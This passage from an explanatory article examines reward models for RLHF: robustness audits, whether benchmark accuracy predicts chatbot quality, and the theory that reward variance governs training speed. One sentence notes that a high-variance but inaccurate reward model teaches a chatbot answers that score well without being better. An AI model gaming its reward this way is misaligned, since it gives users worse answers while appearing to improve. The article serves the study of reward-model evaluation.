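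The experiment also can't show whether robust reward models produce better chatbots, because it compares each reward model only with itself. A reward model that produced equally bad chatbots from clean and altered text would have a win rate near 50% and look excellent. The results suggest that reward models whose judgments change easily when text is altered also produce worse chatbots from altered training text than from clean text. This is useful but not very surprising, particularly since the audit and the training both used the RM-Bench chat data.

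### Clean accuracy as a predictor

These experiments matter more when clean accuracy doesn't predict which reward models produce good chatbots. Whether it does depends mainly on how the developer uses the reward model.

Benchmark scores best predict a reward model's performance in use when the model only selects among finished answers. For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had reward models pick the best of several solutions to coding and mathematics problems, and those with higher benchmark scores improved the results more. Malik and colleagues also found a strong correlation between scores on RewardBench 2 and results from best-of-N sampling. This makes sense because both the benchmark and the application involve ranking several answers to one prompt.

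Reinforcement learning is less predictable. Malik and colleagues found that results can be much worse when the reward model and the chatbot it trains come from different families of language models. A developer who picked the top model on the benchmark could therefore end up with a poor chatbot. The negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* applied only to the top models. Small differences in score may reflect overfitting to the benchmark more than skill, so the correlation doesn't mean that a reward model scoring 60% would train a better chatbot than one scoring 90%.

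### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical explanation for the weak link. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. If the chatbot's likely answers all have nearly the same score, the optimiser gets little signal to favour one over another.

The paper measures this with reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score for a given prompt. Each answer is weighted by how likely the chatbot is to write it. Suppose a chatbot writes three answers, A, B and C, equally often, and C is the best and A the worst.

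| | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First reward model** | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| **Second reward model** | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2 of 3 | 0.127 |

The first reward model is perfectly accurate, but it gives the answers nearly identical scores. The second wrongly scores B above C, but its scores steer the chatbot strongly away from A.

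Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the chatbot's average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The first model's variance is 1,900 times smaller than the second's, so its minimum time is about 12 times longer. The actual time can be longer than the minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

Multiplying all the scores by a large number would raise their variance, and developers commonly rescale scores so that different reward models are comparable. But rescaling may not help if most of a model's score range covers answers that the chatbot almost never writes. For example, the model might give gibberish a score of −1 and every sensible answer about 0.5. The overall spread of its scores would then look normal, but the scores of the answers that matter in training would still be close together.

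The paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrong. In the extreme case, the inaccurate model ranks at most 2 in n pairs correctly, where n is the number of possible answers. A model could reach that figure by putting one excellent answer at the top and ranking all the others in reverse. With 100 possible answers, it would rank only 99 of 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%. Training with it could still work well if it led the chatbot straight to the excellent answer.

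This second proof applies to a simplified chatbot in which every possible answer has its own adjustable probability, so that, unlike in a real chatbot, learning about one answer reveals nothing about similar ones. Experiments by Razin and colleagues on language models with up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, a chatbot trained with an imperfect reward model did better than one trained directly on the true reward, because the imperfect model's scores had higher variance.

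Accuracy still matters because it affects whether training improves the chatbot's answers. Variance affects how fast the chatbot can learn, so with a high-variance but inaccurate reward model, it will quickly learn to produce answers that score well but aren't better.

Variance also depends on the chatbot. A reward model might separate a weak chatbot's answers clearly but give a strong chatbot's answers almost identical scores. In that case, no single benchmark score can identify the best reward model for every chatbot. This might partly explain why Malik and colleagues found that results depend on the match between reward model and chatbot, although they did not test this.

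One category of the benchmark, "Ties", measures more than the order of the scores. It asks questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model scores well if it puts every right answer above every wrong one and the distance between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. Large differences between "red" and "green" would increase the reward variance but teach the chatbot an arbitrary preference.

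The penalty on paraphrases could both help and harm training by reducing reward variance. Many of a chatbot's answers to a prompt are near-paraphrases of each other, and the penalty pulls their scores together. That removes differences due only to wording, which should make training more reliable. But if the penalty also shrinks the differences between good and mediocre answers, chatbots could learn more slowly from a more robust reward model. The two experiments by Wu and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because they used the reward model only to pick the highest-scoring answer, which depends only on the order of the scores. To settle the question, researchers could train chatbots by reinforcement learning with and without the penalty, and track both the reward variance and people's judgments of the answers.
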